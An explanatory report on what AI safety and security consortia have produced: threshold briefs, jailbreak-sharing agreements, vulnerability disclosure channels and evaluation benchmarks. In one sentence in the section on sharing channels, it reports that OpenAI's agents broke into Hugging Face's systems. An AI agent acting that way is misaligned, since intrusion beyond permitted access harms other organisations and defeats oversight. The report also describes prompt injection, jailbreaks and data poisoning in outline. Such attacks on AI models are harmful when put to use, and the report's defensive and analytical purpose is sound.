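# What AI Safety and Security Consortia Have Produced: Standards, Threat Lists, Disclosure Channels and Evaluations

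## What are AI safety and security consortia, and how can their output be judged?

An AI safety or security consortium is a standing body in which competing organisations work together on the risks of artificial intelligence by sharing information or producing documents, software or tests. Safety work concerns harm that an AI system might do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, while security work concerns attacks on AI systems and, increasingly, attacks that use them. Five of eight prominent bodies began after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, two of them in the summer of 2026, though the Partnership on AI dates from 2016.

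The consortia work on different subjects. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic (2023) announced with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, deals with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) deals with more everyday concerns. OASIS Open (2024), the standards organisation that hosts it, said these include model theft and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA, 2021) said in its founding release that it would write technical standards for certifying where a picture or video came from. MLCommons runs benchmarks, which are standardised tests for comparing systems. The security non-profit OWASP started its generative AI project in May 2023 with a list of the ten most critical risks in applications that use large language models.

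The two newest bodies belong to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites in June to coordinate fixes for flaws in open-source software, the freely reusable code that most commercial systems depend on. The chip maker Nvidia started the Open Secure AI Alliance a month later. The Stack reported that Nvidia handed it to the Foundation on 2 September.

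| Body | Founded | Members | Host | Main kind of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | September 2016 | Companies, universities, civil-society and media groups | Own non-profit | Guidance on responsible practice |
| MLCommons | December 2020 | Chip makers, AI developers, universities | Own non-profit | Benchmarks |
| C2PA | February 2021 | Founders: Adobe, Arm, BBC, Intel, Microsoft, Truepic | Joint Development Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation | Technical specification |
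| OWASP GenAI Security Project | May 2023 | Over 600 volunteer experts, over 130 companies (March 2025) | OWASP Foundation | Threat lists and guides |
| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI (2025) | Own non-profit | Briefs, technical reports, private information exchange |
| CoSAI | July 2024 | More than 45 partner organisations (July 2025) | OASIS Open | Security guides and frameworks |
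| Akrites | June 2026 | 19 founders, including Anthropic, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and OpenAI | Linux Foundation | Confidential repair and disclosure of software flaws |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | July 2026 | More than 120 organisations (August 2026), without OpenAI or Anthropic | Linux Foundation | Open-source tools, draft guidelines |

An output is any concrete product of such a body: a specification, guide, threat list, dataset, test, piece of software or working reporting channel.

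There are other consortia besides those in the table, and some consortia have begun to form joint groups. In May 2026 CoSAI, OWASP's project and several others launched a joint effort to make their guidance consistent. The Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards* (2026) presented the effort as a cure for fragmentation, the same problem CoSAI had cited when it launched two years earlier. A month after MOSAIC's launch, the Linux Foundation announced the Appia Foundation to write criteria for auditing AI systems. Many of the same companies belong to several consortia. Microsoft was a founder or inaugural partner of at least six of the eight in the table, so the number of consortia a company has joined reveals very little about it.

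Consortia differ more than you would expect from their mission statements in who may write their documents and who may approve them. Anyone can contribute to a CoSAI document, but a board approves the official version. CoSAI explains that each sponsoring organisation has one vote on that board, and the technical committee also has one. The Frontier Model Forum admits only firms that can show they develop or deploy frontier models at scale, so its guidance on when a model counts as dangerous comes from the companies whose models the guidance would restrict. Those companies also know the most about the models, which makes the arrangement hard to replace.

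The Forum also has a small budget. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives operating revenue of about $2 million for fiscal 2024 and $3 million for fiscal 2025. Split equally among the six members, the 2025 sum would be $500,000 each. Programmes took 55 percent of spending in one year and 61 percent in the other, and most of the rest went on administration. A separate AI Safety Fund of $12 million, to which charitable foundations also contributed, makes grants to outside researchers. An operating budget of $3 million can support a secretariat that brings the members' experts together and edits what they agree on, but it would cover little of the work of inspecting six of the world's largest AI developers.

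Government-run groups can look much the same from outside. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, founded an AI consortium in 2023 with more than 280 organisations. NIST's published member list includes Amazon, Anthropic, universities, the evaluation group Apollo Research and a seed company, Beck's Superior Hybrids. The Frontier Model Forum joined in February 2024.

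The NIST consortium differs from an industry body in who sets its agenda. Its members sign a research agreement with NIST, which decides what they work on. In May 2026 NIST dropped the word "safety" from the consortium's name, turned its work towards measurement, innovation and adoption, and told existing members to sign an amendment accepting the change. This shift followed the policy of a new administration, whereas an industry body can drift towards what its sponsors want. Like an industry body, NIST is not a regulator, and its consortium passes its draft standards to a standard-setting process that the private sector leads.

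### Why rivals cooperate, and why critics expect signaling

Some threats are shared too widely for one company to deal with alone. Banks, hospitals and AI developers run the same open-source components, and AI models can now find flaws in those components within minutes. The head of Endor Labs, a security company, said at the launch of Akrites that maintainers had patched fewer than 5 percent of the thousands of confirmed flaws from recent months. When many companies report the same flaw separately, or ship conflicting repairs, they take up the scarce time of the volunteers who maintain the code. Members gain more from cooperating on these threats than they give up, so they have little reason to only pretend to cooperate.

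Rival AI companies also share a reputation, since a disaster at one would affect how the public sees them all. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported the news in the context of rising fear of the technology. The three companies are modelling the body on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms.

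Fear of regulation also plays a part, but some companies have sought government oversight. The Open Secure AI Alliance used its founding statement, NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, to urge policymakers not to place blanket restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, however, first wanted their standards body to have federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they turned to a private version after a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. This history suggests that companies don't form joint bodies only to keep government out, though a company that wants oversight may also want to write the rules itself.

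Companies also have a commercial interest in these consortia, because customers who distrust AI buy less of it. When CoSAI launched, the model developer Cohere said it hoped common standards would "encourage wider adoption". On its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, the Open Secure AI Alliance argues that open models extend competition to applications, services and chips, which Nvidia sells.

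These motives are all respectable, but none guarantees that a company will change its conduct. Signaling is activity that mainly affects how outsiders see a company and changes little about what the company does. There is reason to expect it from consortium members, because joining is public and easy, while the way a company trains and tests its models is mostly hidden. If nobody checks members' conduct and nobody is expelled, a member that changes nothing gets the same credit as one that changes a great deal. Critics have worried about this, and about industry influence over lawmaking, from the start. When the Frontier Model Forum began, Confino (2023) quoted a commentator who said policymakers had to make sure that industry input did not produce lax rules. Stan reports that Bill Gates said in September 2026 that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and notes that nobody had yet set out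 what enforcement powers the planned standards body would have. The early record of the chemical industry's safety programme, which had no sanctions, gives the critics some support.

There is also concrete evidence that publicity is part of what companies get from consortia. OWASP's *Become A Sponsor* offers paying companies their logo on each document the project produces, badges for their own websites and joint publicity. At least four of the six people on the Frontier Model Forum's board in its latest annual report had job titles in policy or in public or global affairs. This is weak evidence that publicity is all companies get. OWASP states that sponsorship has no effect on how the project is run, volunteers write its guides, and a threat list can be useful with a logo on the cover. A board member from the policy department may be just the person who can commit a company to something.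 Whether companies get more than publicity depends on what they do with the output.

### Five levels of uptake

For most purposes, the opposite of signaling is binding practice, which a company cannot drop without facing consequences imposed by someone else, such as lost certification, lost market access or a legal penalty. Much conduct falls between the two. A company may sincerely follow a guide for years although nobody would punish it for stopping. It will do so only as long as it finds the guide worth the money, and a race with a competitor can suddenly change that judgment.

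Five levels of uptake make it possible to place an output along this range.

1. *Published.* The output exists and its intended users can get hold of it.
2. *Implemented.* At least one organisation has built it into a product or procedure.
3. *Independently tested.* Somebody outside the company's control has checked that product or procedure against the output. Where the output is a precise specification, this takes the form of conformance testing, with a pass or fail result.
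4. *Required.* A law, a contract, a large customer or a certification programme makes it a condition of doing business.
5. *Enforced.* Somebody has made a company pay for a breach, or stands ready to with the power and the habit of doing so.

A consortium's own website is good evidence that an output has been published, but poor evidence for anything beyond that. Each level has to be established separately, because an output can reach a higher level without passing through the ones below it. A contract can require a guide that no one has tested, for example. Dates and versions matter even at the lowest level. A request for comments is a draft that invites criticism before anyone has adopted it, and a promise is less than a draft. Campus Technology's *Tech Industry Leaders Launch Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reported in August that the Alliance had announced neither a reference architecture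 nor a release schedule for its planned "defense stack". Some members had already released their own tools, but the common stack had not yet been published in a form that users could act on.

Some consortium members distinguish between publishing work and getting it used. Pat Opet, JPMorganChase's head of information security, said at the launch of Akrites that the bank wanted to measure success "in patch deployment, not patch publication".

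Five questions help to identify an output's level and interpret it: who wrote it, who uses it, who checks compliance, what happens after a breach, and whether conduct would differ without it. The last question is the hardest to answer and the easiest to skip. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's 2024 brief on security practices was meant to describe how firms already approached security. Every member could comply fully with such a document without changing anything, so their compliance would not show that it had influenced them. It might still help a newcomer or give a regulator a baseline.

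### The method applied to a plug

The British household plug follows British Standard 1363, which the British Standards Institution first published in 1947. Manufacturers, engineers and safety specialists sit on the committees that write such standards. Nearly every appliance sold for British homes uses the plug. Since 1994, regulations have required most domestic appliances to come fitted with a suitable plug, and an approved outside body must certify the plug's design. Local trading standards officers can have unsafe goods taken off the market and prosecute the seller. The plug therefore reaches all five levels, but the legal duty to supply appliances with one came more than four decades after the standard.

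Whether manufacturers would act differently without the plug standard and the law behind it depends on the part of the standard. The standard fixes the size and position of the pins, which manufacturers would respect without inspection because a plug that does not fit the wall is worthless. It also requires a fuse, and insulating sleeves on two of the pins to keep fingers away from live metal. These cost money, an appliance runs without them, and a shopper cannot judge the quality of a fuse by looking. Counterfeit plugs with useless fuses do turn up for sale. Manufacturers follow these parts of the standard mainly because of testing and penalties.

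Much of what AI consortia write describes safety procedures that a product can work without. A chatbot answers its users just as fluently whether or not its developer followed a guide to testing for dangerous abilities. A format such as C2PA's is useful only if companies share it, because one company's software has to read the records that another company's camera or image generator has made. It is therefore reasonable to expect formats to spread on their own more readily than safety procedures do.

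### Where the method runs out

Outsiders cannot audit a private output. The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, and Akrites describes its whole process as confidentiality-first. The secrecy is reasonable because news of a flaw helps attackers until the flaw is repaired. But although the public knows that a channel exists, it has to take the consortium's word for most of what passes through it. An assessment should therefore record the use of such an output as "not shown" rather than "not used".

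The five levels will also miss influence that leaves no record, and so understate what a consortium has done. An engineer may read a threat list and change a design without citing it, or a civil servant who attended a workshop may carry a phrase from the consortium's brief into a statute. Influence can also be overstated, as when a company credits a guide for precautions it had taken years before. A product, policy or contract that can be shown to have changed after the output appeared, in the way the output recommended, is therefore stronger evidence of influence than a member's statement of support.

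## What practices has the Frontier Model Forum written down, and do its members follow them?

The Frontier Model Forum published 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports between October 2023 and July 2026. Many concern frontier AI frameworks, which are policies that list dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the safeguards the developer will apply if the model acquires them. All six members have published a framework, and these broadly match what the Forum has written. This is poor evidence that the Forum influenced its members, because it mostly wrote down what they were already doing.

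In September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed 23 documents, each with a title and date. They divide by main subject as follows.

| Main subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to July) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks in general | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Biology | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Cyberattacks and security | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Testing methods | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
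| Other | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| All | 1 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 23 |

Eight of the 18 briefs have "preliminary", "emerging" or "early" in their titles. Five of the eight are "preliminary", and the list contains no final version of any of them. This caution is reasonable for the newest brief, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), which covers AI agents that operate specialised biological software, because the combination may create abilities that testing either part alone would miss. It is harder to justify for the two preliminary classifications of safety tests from December 2024, which were still preliminary 19 months later. Tentative documents also seldom commit members to anything, so there is little in them for members to violate.

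### What the main documents contain

The Forum published four technical reports between April and August 2025 on the main parts of a frontier AI framework: deciding which risks count and where the limits lie, testing a model against those limits, applying safeguards, and letting outsiders check the work. At least two of the reports mainly describe existing practice. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says the series incorporates "lessons from early adopters", and its web version examines how members develop their frameworks, including why they concentrate on a few severe and irreversible risks. The Forum calls its report on capability assessments, the tests for dangerous abilities, a "snapshot of current practices".

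The most useful idea in this material is the distinction between four kinds of threshold, the points at which a developer has to do more.

- A *compute threshold* counts the processing power used in training. It is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger.
- A *capability threshold* names something a model can do.
- An *outcome threshold* describes a harmful scenario, and the developer tests how far the model would help someone bring it about.
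- A *risk threshold* sets a limit on the likelihood or severity of harm. It comes closest to what people care about, and nobody can yet estimate it reliably.

Members mostly chose capability thresholds for biology and cyberattacks, as a compromise between what they can measure and what matters.

The Forum came closest to stating a common rule in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a May 2025 brief. A model crosses the threshold for "non-expert uplift" if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them. Crossing it is a reason for more assessment or safeguards, but does not prove that an attack is feasible, since an attacker also needs a laboratory and materials.

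The brief advises developers to use several kinds of evidence together to judge whether a model has reached the threshold. These include benchmark questions, red teaming (in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model) and uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform with the model than with other resources. It also advises developers to check whether the model gets attackers past the steps where they usually get stuck. The brief gives no cutoff score, and the Forum acknowledges that nobody knows which combination of results would be enough to decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

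Some of the other biology briefs are more practical. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Forum sorts test results into those a company should publish, those it should disclose only to trusted experts and those it should keep private. It recommends holding some results back because a detailed account of what a model can do might help an attacker. The Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (July 2025) classifies safeguards against biological misuse.

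The longest treatment of a single danger is *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which the Forum published in February. It describes how a developer first works out who might attack, what steps they would take, and at which step an AI model would make the difference. The developer then tests the model, ideally once before adding safeguards, again with them in place, and a last time close to release. Tests range from hacking puzzles to simulated company networks. The Forum acknowledges that these tests have weaknesses, since a model may have seen a puzzle's solution during training and a simulated network may have no defenders.

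The report describes layers of safeguards that developers commonly combine, such as training a model to refuse, screening its inputs and outputs, limiting who may use it, and giving defenders information and tools. The Forum says the report "does not prescribe an ideal combination of techniques" and that many of the methods need more research.

Even so, the cyber report contains a fair number of sentences about what companies "should" do, most of them in the part on modelling threats. One of these differs between two versions of the report. In the PDF, companies "should articulate" the sequence of steps in an attack, while on the web page they "often articulate" it, which makes it a recommendation only in the PDF. A reader who wanted to hold a member to the report would first have to decide which version to use.

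The report also shows that members share terminology but cite few of the same tests. It lists nine cyber benchmarks, seven of which are cited by only one member each. The other two, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, are each cited by three. Microsoft cites only one benchmark, and no other member cites it. The list may omit private tests, but an outsider could not use the benchmarks on it to compare all six companies.

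The two benchmarks with several users were also becoming too easy for the best models. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that Anthropic's Mythos had become the first model to complete every task in Cybench and had scored 93 percent on SWE-bench Verified (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Once the best models get nearly everything right on a test, developers can no longer use it to measure how much more dangerous the next model is.

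### One threshold in six versions

An appendix to the biosafety brief quotes the relevant threshold from each member's framework as of May 2025. The Forum had issued no newer edition by the end of July 2026, and companies can revise their frameworks, so the comparison below holds for May 2025. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Member | Who receives the help | Compared with | What the help enables |
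|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject expert | Other publicly available research or tools | Reliably producing and deploying a CBRN weapon |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background | Online resources of 2023 | Obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons |
| Google DeepMind | A "low-resourced actor" | No baseline in the quoted text | Causing a mass casualty event |
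| Meta | Small groups of low or moderate skill | Other publicly available research or tools | Succeeding at complex chemical and biological work |
| Microsoft | A low-skilled person (Critical level) or medium-skilled person (High level) | No baseline in the quoted text | Developing and delivering a known CBRN threat |
| OpenAI | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools of 2021 | Creating known biological or chemical threats |

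The Forum is right that these are variations on one idea. All six companies worry about a model that gives dangerous abilities to people who would otherwise lack them, but they differ on who those people are. OpenAI's novice has some technical training, while Microsoft gives a science or engineering education as its example of *medium* skill, so much the same person counts as a beginner in one policy and as medium-skilled in the other. Google's wording concerns resources, which a person may have or lack at any skill level.

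The choice of baseline can change the conclusion of a test. If a new model helps a beginner exactly as much as free tools already on the internet, it adds nothing by Amazon's measure. By OpenAI's measure it could add a great deal, because today's free tools include AI models that did not exist in 2021. The Forum sees merit on both sides, since a fixed year stops the standard from slipping as public tools improve but may over time become too rigid to reflect the real situation. The brief leaves the question open, so two members could both follow it, get identical results for the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

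The safeguards also differed. Anthropic's policy tied its threshold to a fixed set of security and deployment measures. OpenAI required sufficient safeguards before releasing a model at its High level. Meta's framework ruled out releasing a high-risk model until mitigations had lowered the risk, and called for halting development at the critical level. The Forum's brief does not recommend one of these approaches over the others.

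There is evidence that such thresholds can affect what a company does. On 22 May 2025, ten days after the brief came out, Anthropic applied its stricter package, at real cost, to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the biological threshold. But Anthropic was following its own policy, and the threshold the Forum quotes comes from the October 2024 version of that policy, seven months older than the brief.

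Members agree less about cyberattacks than the Forum suggests. The Forum reports that their thresholds have converged on two dangers: models that let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out whole attacks by themselves. In the thresholds it quotes, only Amazon and Microsoft mention the attacker's level of skill. Google's threshold mentions neither skill nor automation and refers to uplift that leads to additional harm "at severe scale". The wording is more consistent on a narrower point, which the Forum also notes, as five of the six name the discovery of software flaws unknown to the software's makers as a sign of danger.

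### The policies came first

Half the Forum's members had published a safety framework before the Forum published anything about how to write one. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The Forum published its first brief on what a framework should contain, *Components of Safety Frameworks*, in November 2024.

Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, however, published theirs in February 2025, after the Forum's November brief. The brief and the private discussions around it may well have helped them decide what to include, but the companies also had another reason to publish that month.

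At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including all six Forum members, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had brokered. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate mitigation. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

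The Seoul deadline explains when companies published their frameworks better than Forum membership does. The last three members published within days of the Paris summit. Companies outside the Forum that had signed in Seoul, including Cohere, G42, Naver and xAI, also produced frameworks or drafts. The Forum itself describes frameworks as "in line with" the Seoul commitments. The commitments had no means of enforcement, and several other signatories missed the deadline without penalty. Still, a public promise with a date and named signatories was enough to get most of the leading developers to produce a document, though it could not ensure that the document was strict.

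In its annual report, the Forum claims a "key role in pioneering frontier AI frameworks". The dates make it unlikely that the Forum invented these frameworks, but it is more plausible that it explained the idea and helped slower members put it into practice. The Forum brought members' experts together and hosted an event on harmonising frameworks at the time of the Paris summit. It is unclear how much any company changed its draft as a result.

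### What membership requires

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, an applicant must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must also publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks and disclose its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. It has to provide evidence of a safety review process that could delay or suspend a release, and of support for safety research, including third-party evaluations. It must also take part in Forum activities and fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years.

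Some of these conditions are substantial. For example, a company whose safety team has no power to delay a product should not qualify under the written criteria. But the Forum does not publish the evidence that applicants supply, and the criteria do not require members to follow its briefs. In practice, the disclosure rule also did not require applicants to have published a frontier AI framework, since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, almost nine months before either had published one.

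The published criteria set out no penalties, such as fines or expulsion, and no procedures for inspecting members after admission or handling complaints. The Forum could presumably still expel a member that behaved outrageously, but the decision would be awkward. Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* explains that the board is made up of representatives of the member companies and that members' fees fund the organisation, so the directors would be judging a competitor and a source of the Forum's funding.

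Independent checking is starting to come from outside the Forum. The Forum published its report on third-party assessments in August 2025. Sixteen months later, six companies agreed with a White House task force to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place by the end of January. Four of the six are Forum members: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) does not list Amazon or Microsoft among the signatories. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. If the auditors check each company against its own framework, the frameworks could reach the third level of uptake, independent testing.

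In October 2023 the Partnership on AI published draft guidance that was more prescriptive than the Forum's. It covered the deployment of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. A developer selected its type of model and planned method of release, and received a list of recommended practices. For the most capable models, the Partnership advised developers to start with staged releases and restricted access before considering open release. Its mixed membership may be why it went beyond describing current practice. But it attached no audit or certification to the guidance, and it had no more power over companies than the Forum has. Its follow-up work in 2024 was narrower, covering how to manage risks from open models.

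### Does a shared vocabulary help?

A defender of the Forum could accept all this and still think the documents worthwhile. Rules on the severe risks of general-purpose models need agreed terms, and in 2023 there were few. A legislator who wants to require a frontier AI framework, as California now does, has to define a threshold and say what counts as evidence of crossing one. Companies are also more likely to describe their practices to one another than to accept a binding text from the start, and comparing the descriptions shows where they disagree. Anyone can compare the six biological thresholds because the Forum printed them together.

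Outsiders use this vocabulary too. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares company frameworks with international risk management standards. It credits the frameworks with concrete mechanisms, such as capability thresholds and triggers for evaluation, and looks for ways the two could reinforce each other. The Forum has also given its views directly to NIST, commenting on drafts in September 2024 and September 2025.

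One reply is that the Forum has stopped developing its vocabulary where a rule would need it most. In May 2025 the Forum noted that nobody had defined "significant" uplift and that "it may be useful to establish consensus" on its meaning. It printed the same sentence in its February 2026 cyber report. Every non-expert threshold depends on that word or a near synonym, so until it is defined, each developer decides for itself whether its model has crossed the threshold. Defining it is hard because it requires agreement on how much extra danger society should accept, which also makes it odd to leave the definition to each company.

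Critics can also argue that a law using the members' categories could repeat their omissions. The cyber report notes that frameworks generally contain little about highly skilled, well-funded attackers, even though these attackers may be able to do the most harm.

The case for only describing members' practices was stronger in 2024 and 2025, when half the members were still writing their first frameworks. Three members now seem to want more than that. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hope to launch their planned standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The new body could start from the Forum's definitions, which would be a point in the definitions' favour, but before anyone could fail its tests, it would have to set the baselines and define "significant".

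## Which channels exist for sharing incidents and vulnerabilities, and what has passed through them?

AI companies have set up two private channels for sharing dangerous findings and drafted rules for a third. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange jailbreaks, reproducible ways to get a model to give help its safeguards should block, but the Forum has not published how many. Akrites, the Linux Foundation's project for repairing open-source software, had received thousands of reports by August 2026, before its platform was ready. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect reports of AI agents going wrong, was still a request for comments in September. No one could have used these channels to warn Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July.

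### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) attempts to distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. *Information sharing* is an ongoing, usually voluntary exchange of knowledge about risks, in which everyone both gives and receives. *Incident reporting* is formal notice to an authority after an event that meets a set definition, which a law or agreement usually requires. *Incident response* means containing an incident and repairing the damage.

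A company that finds a new jailbreak and tells its competitors about it is sharing information. If someone uses the jailbreak to cause serious harm, the company may have to report the event to a regulator, while its engineers respond by blocking the method and looking for other people who used it.

The Forum argues that confusing these activities makes all of them work worse. Companies would tell competitors less about near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, if doing so created a duty to report them to a regulator. And a regulator may have nobody able to act on the reports it receives. The Forum also warns against broad definitions, which could make serious reports harder to spot, and against deadlines that fall before a company can work out what went wrong. These warnings are sensible, but they also suit the Forum's members, who would have to file the reports.

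Akrites and SAFE do not fit neatly into this scheme. Akrites accepts reports of flaws that may not have been exploited yet and helps repair them, so it combines sharing with something close to response. SAFE would set triggers and deadlines, as incident reporting does, but companies would report to a private body that could not punish them.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum announced its information-sharing agreement on 28 March 2025. A year later, the Forum's six members were still the only participants. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three kinds of information that they may exchange.

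- *Vulnerabilities* are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the data a model learns from.
- *Threats* are attempts to manipulate a model or get into it without permission, including information about who the attackers are and how they work.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking, or acting without human direction.

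A member that finds something in one of these categories can pass it to the others through a confidential system the Forum set up, and the public sees only the Forum's occasional updates. Members that receive the information may use it only for nine listed purposes, which include improving safeguards, designing safety tests, preparing for incidents and fixing their own systems. The Forum describes the agreement as voluntary and mentions no deadline for sharing or penalty for not sharing.

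In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said it had also used its information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data on "dual-use prompts", which are requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In May, the Forum added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms.

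Neither document gives a count or describes any case, so an outsider cannot tell how many jailbreaks the companies shared in the first year, whether all six contributed, or what any of them changed as a result. On the five-level uptake scale, the agreement counts as implemented based on the Forum's own statement, and nobody independent has tested that claim.

The channel may still carry useful material. Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a flaw in one AI system is often present in similar systems. A company that hears about a rival's jailbreak can try it on its own models the same day, and the rival reveals little by mentioning it. Telling competitors what an unreleased model can do reveals much more. The Forum's examples of what members exchanged are consistent with this, since they include jailbreaks and vulnerabilities but no finding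 about a dangerous capability. That is weak evidence, because the Forum would have good reasons not to publicize such a finding.

The Forum wants to extend the exchange to other frontier AI companies and perhaps to governments. In May 2026 it was still describing this as a plan.

### What a confidential channel can publish

An organization can run a confidential exchange and still publish figures about it, as the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) has done. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded GIFCT in 2017, and its members share a database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints that software computes from images or videos. A company that finds a terrorist video can add the video's hash to the database, with a label for the type of content, without sharing the video itself. Other members check new uploads against the database and decide under their own rules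 what to do about a match.

According to GIFCT's 2020 transparency report, the database held roughly 300,000 distinct hashes, about 250,000 for images and 50,000 for videos. The report also broke the total down by type of content, with material glorifying terrorist acts making up about 70%. Figures like these don't reveal which videos the companies recognise, so publishing them does not help propagandists.

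The Forum could not copy this directly, because a known video keeps its fingerprint, while anyone can reword a jailbreak. It would first have to decide when two jailbreaks count as the same one. Totals also don't measure quality. Civil-liberties groups have complained for years that outsiders cannot inspect GIFCT's hashes to see whether companies have wrongly included lawful material, such as news footage of an attack. But the Forum could publish three figures without helping an attacker: how many items members shared each year, how many members contributed, and how often a recipient changed a safeguard as a result.

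### Competition law

Rivals who exchange confidential information take a legal risk. Competition law in the United States and Europe forbids competitors from coordinating their prices or output, and an exchange of commercial plans can be evidence that they did. Sharing a jailbreak is unlikely to cause legal trouble. The Forum's third category, capabilities of concern, is riskier because a warning about an unreleased model may reveal a company's product plans. If six leading developers agreed to hold back a type of model, a competition authority might treat the agreement as a restriction of output, even if their reasons were good.

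The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law. The narrow categories and the list of permitted uses should help, since a company that used a shared finding to plan its sales would break the agreement. But no court has ruled on the arrangement.

Companies that share information about cyberattacks face less antitrust risk. In 2014 the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A 2015 law exempted such sharing from antitrust liability, although Congress let the law lapse for six weeks in the autumn of 2025. Both measures concern threats to computer systems, so they clearly cover an attacker's internet address but may not cover a prompt that gets a chatbot to help with a pathogen. The Forum's members therefore probably have less legal protection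 when they share information about biology than when they share information about hacking.

But antitrust law is a weak reason for publishing nothing. Competition authorities worry most about rivals learning each other's current plans, which a yearly total for all six companies would not reveal.

### Akrites and the flood of software flaws

Akrites deals with flaws in ordinary open-source software. AI models can now find these flaws faster than people can repair them. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month. By August 2026 it was getting roughly 70 (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that the kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because people running the same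 AI tools kept reporting the same flaws.

Checking candidate flaws now takes longer than finding them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's scanning found more than 29,000 candidate flaws in six months, and that its staff had checked about 6,000 of them to see whether they were real. By publishing these figures, Anthropic has been more open about its own searches than the Forum has been about its exchange.

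The Linux Foundation designed Akrites as a single channel for companies that find software flaws to report them to the volunteers who maintain the software. A report is supposed to pass through four stages.

1. *Intake.* A finder sends the flaw to Akrites' response team, which member companies help to staff.
2. *Checking.* The team confirms that the flaw is real and merges duplicate reports.
3. *Repair.* The team prepares a fix with the software's maintainers. If an important package has no active maintainer, Akrites makes the fix itself.
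4. *Disclosure.* Akrites coordinates the announcement, and everyone who uses the software can install the fix.

Perron (2026), who directs the response team, told the maintainers on a public security mailing list that Akrites would by default have a patch ready before disclosing anything. This goes further than the private list Linux distributors already use to coordinate, which handles only the last stage. The launch announcement gave no deadline in days for fixing a flaw or making it public.

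Each Akrites member must lend between one and ten engineers and pay a fee that depends on its membership tier, according to Poireault's 19 August article, *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (2026). This is a bigger commitment than putting a logo on a document, because the engineers could have been working on the company's own products.

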